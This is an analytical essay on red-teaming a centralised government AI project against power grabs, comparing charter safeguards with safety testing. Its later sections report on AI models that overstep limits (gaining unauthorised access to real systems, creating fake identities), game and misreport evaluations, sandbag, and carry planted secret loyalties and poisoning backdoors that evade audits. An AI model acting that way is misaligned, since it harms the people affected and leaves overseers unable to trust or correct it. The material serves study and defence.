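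The red team would then leave training alone and misuse a model that the board had already approved. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves strategic uses to others, partly to stop the board itself from becoming too powerful. The board would therefore have no clear authority over a president who used an approved model to search for opponents' tax mistakes, gave his party early access or threatened to cut off an ally.

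Pause protocols would let any technician who suspected an imminent danger halt a training run through a single designated colleague, as a worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. The technician might have to justify the halt to the project's own monitors within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. The board would have the final say on restarting.

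This could interrupt an attempt to plant a secret loyalty, if a technician noticed it during training. But the dangers that Hastings-Woodhouse lists as reasons to stop are mostly things a model might do, such as trying to escape or manipulating its overseers, so the charter would have to add tampering by a human. A halt would also leave finished models running, and a plotter would be using those. She suggests, as an example, that the project might tolerate a higher risk of concentrated power than of irreversible loss of control, and a power red team would want to know who would set that level.

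**Automated research.** Technicians can't pull the cord if AI has replaced them. The plan for automated research would therefore limit how much authority people give AI systems and how much those systems may speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that research running 30 times faster could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. The plan may be the best of the seven features against secret loyalties, since the route that Forethought considers most likely begins with an executive replacing human researchers. But it doesn't settle whom the AI workers obey, so a few of them could stay well within the limits and still be working for the director.

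**Dissent and whistleblowing.** Staff could take a safety concern to a panel through a representative who keeps their names secret, and could appeal if the panel ruled against them. This is based on a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission process in which three reviewers, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examine a technical disagreement. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying an intelligence system called CRITIC, which cut the time for an urgent warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

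These channels would help against a corrupt engineer or director. But if the warning were about the president, the emergency channel would deliver it to the president. The charter would need a second recipient, such as a committee of Congress that includes the opposition.

Federal employees who dissented openly have recently been treated in different ways. E&E News' *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning* reports that in July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency put close to 150 employees on leave after a public letter of protest, against internal legal advice, and later fired some of them. But PEER, a group that supports public employees, reports that people who signed similar letters at NASA and the National Science Foundation faced no discipline. All of these employees protested in public, so their treatment is fairly weak evidence about how a confidential channel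 would work. Confidentiality might also give little protection if only four people knew the secret.

A special inspector general would check whether the project followed its own rules and look for weaknesses in them, while a separate team would estimate the chance of disaster at each checkpoint. Inspectors general can demand records and receive complaints from whistleblowers, and the Defense Department's already reports its findings to Congress twice a year. With the right experts, the auditors could expose favoured access, unlogged use and perhaps a secret loyalty in the AI.

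But the president can remove the auditor as well. A federal judge found in September 2025 that Trump had broken the law when he dismissed a group of inspectors general that January without giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, as Government Executive (2025) reported. The judge did not reinstate them. A charter could require the special inspector general's files to go to Congress automatically on the day of a dismissal, so that a president could not hide an audit by firing the auditor.

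**Planning for an internal coup.** The intelligence and planning division would prepare for several crises, including an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse says that stopping them might take an emergency shutdown or the army. She is right to include this scenario, but she gives it only a few lines and considers only plotters inside the project. She also suggests that the division could sit in the Defense Department, which answers to the president. A president could falsely claim that the staff were attempting a coup and use the plan to send troops into the data centres. The plan would have to specify who decides that a coup is happening, and it would be safer if the person who commands the troops could not decide alone.

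The same division would track foreign progress. She wants it kept separate from the teams building AI so that those teams cannot exaggerate a threat to justify going faster. This separation would make it harder for the project's staff to control what overseers know, but it would not stop a president from exaggerating the threat himself.

The remaining feature is research into how to verify that countries keep to agreements on AI, including chips that run only with a licence. Other countries might use such tools to check that the project had no hidden training run, which would make exclusive access harder to conceal. But whoever issued the licences might be able to switch off other people's chips, which is close to the coercion this section of the charter ought to prevent.

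### Safety features and an abusive sponsor

Most of these features assume a sponsor who wants the project to be safe and needs help noticing when it isn't. Hastings-Woodhouse says in a footnote that the risks of concentrated power deserve serious thought but are outside her scope, so it would be unfair to call the gaps mistakes. Still, copying the design into a charter shouldn't be assumed to deal with power grabs. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains that an AI that does exactly what its user wants is still catastrophic if the user is staging a coup. Such a model could pass every one of the board's safety checks.

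Someone who believes in good charters can reply that much of the same machinery could also guard against power grabs. The risk monitors could estimate the chance of a power grab at each checkpoint, and the auditors could look for hidden loyalties as well as hidden faults. The drafters could add the measures against abuse that Forethought recommended in 2025, such as models that follow the law and a ban on any one person directing enough military AI for a coup. Forethought also recommended buying military AI from several providers, which is harder if the project has absorbed the other providers.

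Hadshar and Davidson suggest rules to guard against power grabs that don't need a coup. The charter could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, which would give managers fewer favours to hand out. It could also restrict the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. They say such rules protect people less reliably than competition does, because the government can change a policy more easily than it can recreate a rival developer.

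Even rules that a leader could remove may do some good. Forethought argues that many leaders might think about seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. A president who would have to fire a board, replace an auditor and explain a frozen training run to Congress might never try. This seems plausible for an opportunist, but less so for someone who took office already planning to seize power.

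### A charter on the shelf

Forethought's policy paper proposes writing a "coup-proof" template for a government-led project in advance. The template would provide for a board representing several interests, oversight that still works under secrecy rules, an expiry date, compulsory outside audits, and access guarantees that prevent one company from controlling everything from the chips to the models.

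These ideas fill some of the gaps in the safety features. Companies or allied governments could appoint some board members, whom the president could not simply replace with friends, although American courts might not let outsiders control a federal agency. An expiry date would close the project by default, so its supporters would need a majority to keep it open, whereas otherwise its opponents would need one to close it. The drafters would still have to decide who gets the weights when the project closes.

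Oversight under secrecy is probably the hardest part of a charter to write. The same paper suggests keeping full logs of the government's AI use as official records, having software flag suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee, and letting whistleblowers in national security jobs speak to Congress. A red team could test the flagging software fairly easily by checking whether the people who run it can also change what it flags.

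The proposal is only a few lines long and calls for someone else to do the drafting. Its main argument is that a government would probably set up such a project in response to a crisis, when officials tend to adopt a plan that already exists. If the only plan available gives everything to the president, they may well use it.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, gives this some independent support. It looked at the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19, and concluded that crises usually put existing arrangements into operation and that attempts to build institutions from nothing afterwards tend to fail. It also describes how an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons was ready years before governments agreed the Kigali Amendment in 2016. That example shows that a draft prepared early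 can be used later, but not that governments in a panic choose the draft with the most checks in it.

A ready-made charter could also make a centralised project more likely, because ministers would have one less reason to hesitate. That would be an odd result for Forethought, which advised in 2025 against centralising unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. Forethought would presumably reply that the project might happen anyway, and that a red team can spend months attacking a template but perhaps only a weekend on a charter written during an emergency.

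A government might also adopt only the parts it liked. Chatham House recommends a fixed core with modules that governments can match to the crisis. This makes sense for most agreements, but if a coup-proof template put outside audits in a module, an ambitious president could drop them as too slow and keep the emergency powers. The drafters should therefore put the main checks in the core. Because legislators might have only a few hours to read the bill in a crisis, the red team could also attack the template repeatedly, removing a different safeguard each time, and give them a short list of the clauses whose removal made a power grab easy.

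## The view that a single project is itself the danger

A charter could pass every test in the earlier sections and still create a dangerous project. On this view, the best protection against a developer that abuses its power is another developer with equally good AI, and a single project would remove that protection. A red team that only repairs the draft charter accepts its most dangerous clause, which gives one organisation all frontier development. The team would therefore have to compare the project with realistic alternatives, and it would need permission to tell the government not to launch.

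Hadshar and Davidson make this case most fully in Forethought's 2024 note on whether the West should have just one project. By "the West" they mostly mean the United States. They call development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the stage when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Several companies under strict safety rules would not count as centralised, even if an official body had to approve each large training run.

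### What changes when several projects become one

A merger would remove most of the pressure on American companies to race each other, although teams inside the project might still compete. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that regulation could also slow the companies down, and that competition has some good effects. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

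Customers may put little pressure on companies, though. In the discussion of Forethought's note, a critic later observed that several companies had released models that plainly lied, and many people kept using them because they were so capable. One of the note's authors agreed that this counted a little against competition, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better.

A merger might not add much time for a pause, either. Pooling all American chips might lengthen the lead over China, but bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might shorten it, and China could blockade Taiwan to slow the project down. A president who had merged the companies to beat China would also find a pause hard to explain. In a paper quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025), Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his co-authors similarly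 write that supporters of such a project assume rivals will accept a lasting disadvantage rather than act to prevent it.

Critics of the note have a better argument on security. One reply to Forethought uses invented numbers to argue that a single project would be more secure. If a thief had a 50 per cent chance of stealing a single project's model weights, having to divide the effort among three companies might reduce the chance to 33 per cent at each, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to about 70 per cent. One of Forethought's authors accepted that a single project would probably be more secure, but thought the US government could protect between two and five projects to a high standard, which might be enough. Forethought also notes that a crash programme could be very large. Three companies with 100 employees each might become one project with 1,000, which would give spies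 more people to recruit.

They expect the clearest harm from a single project to be concentrated power. Engineers at rival companies are among the few people who could recognise something wrong with a competitor's model, and they have good reason to say so publicly. Companies also compete to sell better AI to more people at lower prices, so under a monopoly, everyone outside it would probably have weaker AI. When one critic replied that people could wait a few more years for the benefits, they answered that a very large gap in capability, even if brief, makes totalitarianism more likely.

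A merger would also bring the project closer to the government. The president has limited time and can supervise one project much more closely than five. The project would get more of the state's resources, and neither the project nor the government would be in a good position to restrain the other.

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer public projects to private ones, but their Forethought note on AGI and world government supports this point. They think a private company is the developer least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government has an army, can monitor it and can take it over. A government-led project has no such supervisor. Other countries might be able to restrain it, but perhaps only by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

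### How firmly they hold it

Hadshar and Davidson think centralising AI development is probably bad overall because it concentrates power. They had seen no plan with checks nearly strong enough, and they ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. But they call the question of whether to centralise very unclear and list several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be secure enough, governments would fail to regulate a race between companies, China would be unable to speed up as much as they expect, or someone will design a charter that works. The danger from AI itself might also outweigh the danger from people, though they doubt it.

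They also think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. If they are right, it is misleading to compare a carefully drafted charter with the companies as they are today, or a badly run monopoly with perfectly regulated competition. Both good versions depend on a competent government, so a fair comparison should assume the same president, courts and civil service in each case.

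Neither author appears to have changed their view since. In the discussion of Forethought's note, one later reported being more worried about races, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in March 2026 that a Manhattan Project for AI would probably be bad, especially if it involved only one country and one company. She was also wary of a fully international project, because people would have to design a powerful new institution from scratch and get it right.

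She and MacAskill prefer a model based on Intelsat, which managed a global satellite network. An international body would govern AI development but contract the work out to several companies with similar capabilities. This arrangement would probably not survive a massive intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that one developer leaves the others behind. A government could also adopt MacAskill's own proposal in Forethought and end up with a single developer, because it allows the body to hire "a company or companies".

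Supporters of centralisation sometimes reply that it will happen anyway. Hadshar and Davidson agree that, if so, it would be better to start on a good version early, but they aren't convinced that it will. Rising costs push towards fewer developers, though not necessarily one. For example, if it cost $100 billion to train a frontier model and the market was worth $250 billion, two companies could split the market and both make a profit. Governments can also get involved in AI through defence contracts and partnerships, without merging developers. A red team that accepted without checking that a merger was inevitable would rule out its most important recommendation from the start.

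### Limited government and the One Ring

Some people reach the same conclusion from a general distrust of government ownership. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, where the state owns the companies, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that people find out which ideas work through competition, and that under government ownership officials would instead decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses were worthwhile. He would rather address AI's risks through broadly applied taxes or regulations.

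Much of this argument is about innovation, and a project could be slow and wasteful without helping anyone seize power. But an official who wanted to reward friends with early access would need the discretion Thierer describes. In *Who should own AI?*, the Straits Times columnist Vikram Khanna (2026) argues that the state should act as a referee rather than the main player. This point is more useful for a red team, because a state that ran the only developer would have to investigate itself.

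Partial ownership can create a similar conflict of interest. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public shareholding ties the public interest to company profits and valuations. A finance minister relying on those shares to fund pensions might not want an inspector to halt a training run.

Other critics compare a single successful project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The Ring is powerful enough to dominate the world, and several wise characters refuse it because they fear what it would do to them. The critics warn that a project's good intentions may not last.

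On this view, most people behave decently partly because they depend on others with similar amounts of power, who can object, refuse to help or leave. A leader with unrivalled AI would depend on other people much less. The job would also attract people who wanted that kind of power, so even an admirable first director might have a worse successor. And if every leader were kind, everyone else would still live by the project's permission, as a slave with a kind master lives by the master's.

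A novel isn't evidence about real institutions, where presidents leave office and directors lose their jobs, and Tolkien's Ring corrupts people by magic. The argument also barely addresses how quickly power changes people. Still, it is a good reason for a red team not to rely on the proposed director's character. References come from colleagues who were able to say no to the director, so they are weak evidence of how the director will behave when nobody can. Supporters of the argument would have more trust in a decision to build the project if the decision-makers took the moral case against the project seriously. A red team could test this by asking the project's sponsors to write that case themselves.

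### Centralising only the expensive part

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a stricter version of their rule allowing companies to adapt the project's models and compete to sell access. Under it, the project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies.

The project could train a large general model and check it for dangerous abilities, then let different companies adapt it for hospitals, law firms, and any paying customer. The government would still decide whether the next very expensive training run goes ahead, so it would keep some ability to pause development. But an opposition party that one company turned away could go to another.

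This arrangement is still centralised by their definition, and much of the danger remains. If someone hid a secret loyalty in the general model, every company might inherit it. The project could also withhold its newest model indefinitely by saying that safety testing was unfinished. A charter could set a deadline of, say, 60 days, after which the companies receive the model unless a body outside the project finds a specific danger. The red team should also attack the access terms. If the companies reach the model through the project's own computers, the director could cut any of them off in an afternoon. Giving them copies of the weights would make that much harder, but it would also make theft harder to prevent.

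The charter's drafters would also have to decide how much companies may add to a model through later training, and it would be fair to expect them to explain their choice. If later training supplies a lot of the model's skill, strong companies could act as a real check on the project, but they might start racing each other again. Limiting later training to small adjustments would stop the race but also remove most of the check.

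Others would keep the developers in private hands and spread their ownership widely. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy their shares. The host government would regulate them but promise not to seize them, and the companies could place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder.

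Bostrom compares ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Even if all Americans, about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, had equal stakes in a nationalised project, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, because everyone else would have nothing. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, so a stock market might spread the gains more widely than an American state project would.

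Owning a small share of a company does not give someone the power to stop its chief executive. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others, which might go to founders, carry 1,000. He is neutral on whether there should be one company or several. If there is only one, governments might restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. A red team should treat that arrangement much like a centralised project, whoever owns the shares.

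### When the companies are the problem

Competition is a poor safeguard if the competitors already have too much power. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders objects that a handful of billionaires are deciding the future of AI with almost no democratic input. He would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest companies, paid in shares. The government would get voting rights and half the seats on each board, so that it could block harmful decisions. He introduced a bill to do this on 18 June 2026, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

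*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) makes a similar complaint without calling for public ownership. It argues that a few private companies increasingly decide who can work on frontier AI and which research those people may do, and that the companies justify this by appealing to safety. Safety is also a familiar argument for a centralised project.

These critics are right that nobody elected the owners. But giving one government half the votes in every company would weaken the rivalry that is supposed to protect people from that government. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes narrower proposals for public shares without votes, and for "golden shares" that let a government veto decisions when public safety is at risk. A veto is much less useful than votes to someone planning a power grab, because it can stop a company from releasing a model but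 can't make its engineers build a disloyal one.

One company might also win outright. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight, cheap public access to models nearly as good as the leader's best, and a limit on how far ahead the leader can get. Under that limit, the leader would have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. They think such measures could make outright domination very unlikely if governments carried them out well, but that is a lot to assume.

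Having more developers also raises the chance that at least one of them is bad. A critic of Forethought's note compares each new AI project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some disastrous ones, and concludes that people should draw as few as possible. The critic was worried about AI that escapes control, but the same reasoning applies to human leaders. If one leader in ten would attempt a power grab, as in the earlier example of a coalition, the chance that at least one of five unrelated developers has such a leader is 41 per cent, but the chance that three or more do is below 1 per cent.

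Which of those figures matters depends on whether the honest developers could stop a dishonest one. If attack is much easier than defence, or if the dishonest developer is far ahead, one bad leader may be enough for a power grab, and five developers are worse than one. If the others can expose the plot and defend the institutions under attack, five are much better. The authors replied that a single bad system with no rivals worried them more than a bad system among powerful good ones. Their view seems more plausible while developers are close in capability, so a red team would need a current estimate of the gap between them.

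### What a fair comparison would measure

To compare the arrangements, suppose a president wants to use the best available model to search his opponents' tax records for minor mistakes and leave no record of the search.

The red team could begin by counting how many people must agree to a power grab for it to succeed. In a government-run project, these might be the president, the director and whoever controls the logs. If the president can replace the other two with people who will cooperate, the true number is close to one. Having five competing companies instead may not help much, because the president needs only one of them to cooperate.

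An improper request from the president is more likely to be discovered when AI development is spread across several companies than when it is centralised in one project. Today, a company that refuses such a request knows what the president asked for. When Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance, the disagreement became public. In a centralised project, the person who refuses may be an employee bound by secrecy rules. The red team could measure the difference with a drill in which someone makes a harmless improper request under each arrangement, counting the days until a court, a legislator or a journalist hears of it.

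The test would also need to count the rivals who could resist. A developer should count only if it has its own weights and computing power and could keep serving the opposition after the president told it to stop. By that standard, five American companies may count as fewer than five rivals. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model in June, when Anthropic was also under export controls. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. A role-play with people who have run such companies might show how many would hold out for a month.

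Safeguards can change these counts in unexpected ways. Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours the example of a well-meaning company that secretly builds an off switch into its models in case a government uses them to seize power. An audit for secret loyalties would remove that protection. Letting companies keep hidden controls over an army would be hard to defend, but the red team should still record that the audit leaves the government with one fewer rival.

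The team should decide before it starts what result would make it advise against launch. It might do so if, compared with the best realistic alternative, misuse of the project would need fewer people to agree, face fewer rivals able to resist, and take longer to discover. If the results were mixed, the choice would depend partly on how much the monopoly was likely to improve safety, and the legislature should make that choice after seeing the counts.

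Some people who want the project to go well would consider it a waste of effort to question whether to centralise at all. One reply to Forethought argues that a president and a few close advisers will make that decision, while more junior officials will work out the details and be easier to persuade. That is probably true of a project already under way. But a red team that may only discuss the details lets the president easily claim that experts approved the whole plan, so the team should at least state publicly that it was not allowed to recommend against the project.

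## How this differs from red-teaming AI models for safety, and which should come first

Suppose a centralised project has finished its best model. The model is honest with its users and refuses to help anyone make a pathogen. Testers have failed to trick it into breaking its rules, and it lets its operators switch it off. It also obeys the president. When the president orders it to take over the army's communications and prepare a broadcast announcing that the legislature has been dissolved, it does both very well.

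A safety red team looks for dangerous behaviour in an AI model or ways outsiders could misuse it. It could have tested this obedient model for a year and passed it every time. The weakness is in the arrangement that let one person give the order, and a power red team would examine that arrangement. But many people who work on AI safety would reply that nobody can yet build a model this reliable, and that doing so should come first.

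### The two tests compared

| | Safety red team | Power red team |
|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | A model and the software around it | The charter, appointments, contracts and people |
| Opponent | An outsider, or the AI itself | Someone with lawful authority over the project |
| Method | Trick questions, hacking challenges and staged temptations, repeated many times | Role-play, hostile reading of the draft and mock orders |
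| Evidence | Success rates and times over many runs | Specific routes to power and the people each one needs |
| A pass | Attacks rarely work, or take a long time | Every route found needs help from several people who are free to refuse |
| Safe recipients of the findings | Usually the developer | People who could not use them for a power grab |
| When to repeat it | With each new model or safeguard | When the law, the people in charge or the jobs done by AI change |

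Red-teaming for safety and testing for power grabs differ most in their evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its staff need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers could still get past every system's safeguards, so a good result means that an attack is slow and difficult.

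A power red team would have one charter to test and perhaps a few dozen role-players, who would use what they learned in one game to win the next. The team could show that a particular route to power works, but it couldn't credibly estimate that the project has, say, a 3 per cent chance of ending in a coup.

The opponents also face different consequences if caught. According to *AI Integrity*, an insider faces prosecution, while a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers did not intend) faces retraining or retirement. A president who appoints both the chief prosecutor and the project's director may face no such consequence. He can also change the rules partway through, so the person who plays him in a test should be allowed to dismiss the referee.

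The two teams would sometimes score the same behaviour in opposite ways. If the model refused the president's order, a power red team would record a success, but a safety red team might reasonably record that the model had disobeyed an authorised operator. That could be an early sign of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop. The charter therefore has to specify, before either team starts, which orders a model should refuse. Otherwise the project's leaders can quote whichever result they prefer.

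AISI shares its findings with developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards before release, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes. This is safe because developers rarely want their models to be easy to jailbreak. In a centralised project, though, the power red team might be giving its findings to the same person it had role-played, who could use them to seize power.

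A new model is the obvious reason to repeat a safety test, but a test for power grabs can go out of date even when the model stays the same. *Trump v. Slaughter*, for example, would have weakened any charter that relied on officials being protected from dismissal, without any change to the charter's wording.

The two kinds of test overlap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI risks, examined whether these agents might start operating without permission. That depends partly on who gives them access and who monitors them, which a power red team would also want to know. *AI Integrity* lists direct access to the training systems and data as a way in for both a human insider and a misaligned AI.

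Still, a safety assessment may barely cover power grabs. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the three threats covered in Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on "deliberately engineered misalignment", which presumably includes secret loyalties, but it takes up less than a page. The three threats do not include a leader who openly orders an obedient model to help with a coup. That scope may be sensible for a company, but a government could not use a report like this as evidence that its own project was safe from power grabs.

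### Finding a hidden loyalty

Safety testers can help a power red team most when a model's loyalty is secret. Researchers often study this with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and another tries to discover it. In a game run by Marks and colleagues, auditors could recover hidden aims by examining the model's internal workings. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that questioning the model never worked under realistic conditions, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of questioning as mixed.

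In the *Narrow Secret Loyalty* experiment, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

The training file contained 60,237 invented conversations. The model showed the loyal behaviour in some, and refused in similar ones that involved a different politician or a user without the relevant views. In new conversations, all three models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time when the conditions were right, but at most once in 100 conversations with the wrong politician.

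Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using five techniques, such as asking directly or writing the start of an answer for the model to continue. They collected 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. Auditors never found the secret loyalty when they knew only that the model might have one, or when they knew what kind of user triggered it but not whom it served. Once they knew the politician's name, the best success rate was 17 per cent, from direct questions to the middle-sized model, and many techniques still found nothing.

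An automated auditor called Petri also failed to tell the trained models from ordinary ones until it was given both the politician and the trigger. Even then, the smallest trained model showed the loyal behaviour in 40 per cent of Petri's audits, while the same model without the training gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent. An auditor who had tested only the trained model might therefore have reported a loyalty on the basis of answers that the untrained model also gave.

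The auditors could test for every possible beneficiary in turn, but with 50 beneficiaries, 50 possible triggers and 20 audits of each combination, they would need 50,000 audits. A power red team could shorten the list of beneficiaries, because it would already have worked out who stood to gain from controlling the project. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that the number of plausible beneficiaries is small enough to search. That seems right for a centralised project, although the auditors would still have to guess the triggers.

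They could also look for planted examples in the training data. Lamerton and Roger gave another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, samples of 100 conversations and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When about 3 per cent was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These results are useful because a single find could start an investigation. But a sample of 100 with an eighth planted should contain about 12 planted conversations, so most of them probably did not get the highest rating.

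A sample might also miss the planted material. Souly and colleagues, cited by Lamerton and Roger, found that around 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. An auditor reading 100 documents out of many millions would almost certainly see none of the 250. Kwon and colleagues add that harmless-looking training data can pass on a trait, so even reading all of it might not be enough.

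These experiments could understate or overstate how well a real audit would work. Lamerton and Roger did not examine the models' internal workings, which might have revealed more. But the loyalty they planted was fairly crude, and a well-funded attacker would probably do better. The samples were also small, so the difference between detection rates of 10 and 17 per cent means very little.

An attacker could also target the monitoring system. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 planted training examples put a backdoor into a classifier, a separate program that screens a model for dangerous use. The change was subtle enough to escape red-teaming. They recommend that governments get their testing tools from someone other than the supplier of the system being tested. A monopoly would make that difficult.

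Even if auditors found a loyalty in a model, they might not know where it came from. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was found to look up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, and the company said it had not intended this. Investigators can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether somebody caused it on purpose, so they would need records of who changed the training data and who approved the changes.

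None of these methods would find anything in the obedient model, because its loyalty is not hidden. Anyone who could read its rules would see that the president's orders come first. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that public scrutiny and governance might deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones need technical solutions.

### Models that suspect a test

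Most safety tests assume that a model would behave in much the same way if nobody were testing it, but this is getting harder to assume. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases.

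This number alone doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. If the model suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, the suspicion would not help it choose when to misbehave without being caught. Testers should worry more about a model that can tell tests from real work and acts differently in each.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models changed their behaviour in some scenarios when they recognised a test. The company thinks they may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers realise. A model could also sandbag, which means doing badly in a test on purpose, either because it chose to or because a person told it to. The obedient model would have no reason of its own to sandbag, but it might well do so if the president told it to hide its hacking skills from the legislature's inspectors.

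The usual fallback is to watch the model while it works, often by having another AI read its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks, across AISI's tests of new models, the properties that make such monitoring possible. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

METR's October 2026 review is an outside assessment of how much assurance this kind of evidence provides. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"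 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from an internal Anthropic report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Their conclusion would give limited reassurance to a centralised project, because its purpose would be to build more capable models.

Power red teams would have the same difficulty whenever they used a model in a drill. A model that refuses an illegal order from someone playing the director may have worked out that the order is not real. A plotter could also take advantage of a model that mistakes a real order for a drill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude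 gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

A president could tell the obedient model, or even a model trained to follow the law, that its orders were only an exercise. The red team should therefore give the same illegal order twice in an isolated copy of the command system, once as a real order and once labelled as a drill. The model fails if it tries to send troops to the legislature in either case. Obeying the drill order counts as a failure because the model can't verify that the label is true.

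### The case for safety and security first

Some critics of Hadshar and Davidson's argument against a single project think that misaligned AI, or the spread of dangerous technology, could easily matter more than concentrated power. They can point to real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. According to Eastern Eye, it created fake identities to persuade people to approve what it was doing.

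The problem extended beyond one company. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models, with 475 runs each, and all five tried to cheat. When testers asked about the cheating, the models admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time. By contrast, nobody is known to have used AI to overthrow a government.

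In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) make the most detailed case for dealing with security and control before oversight. They spent a year studying how an American project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers and AI researchers. They define superintelligence as AI that is significantly more capable than people at every task.

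Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers. If a spy copied the weights, even an excellent charter would not restrain whoever ran the copy in Beijing. A spy who could change the training data might also plant a backdoor in the American model. If the project kept the spies out but couldn't control its AI, it would hardly matter which leader was supposed to be in charge. So they conclude that oversight of the people in charge matters only if security and control succeed first.

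Many alignment researchers estimated the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at between 10 and 80 per cent. This range comes from conversations with 12 current or former researchers at leading developers, and people who expect trouble may be more likely to choose this work. But even a 10 per cent chance would be a very serious risk.

Harris and Harris also use the fear of concentrated power to argue for winning the race. They think that if the Chinese Communist Party controlled a superintelligence, Xi Jinping would control it personally, with no chance of democratic checks. Checks on an American project take time, and any delay could help China build superintelligence first.

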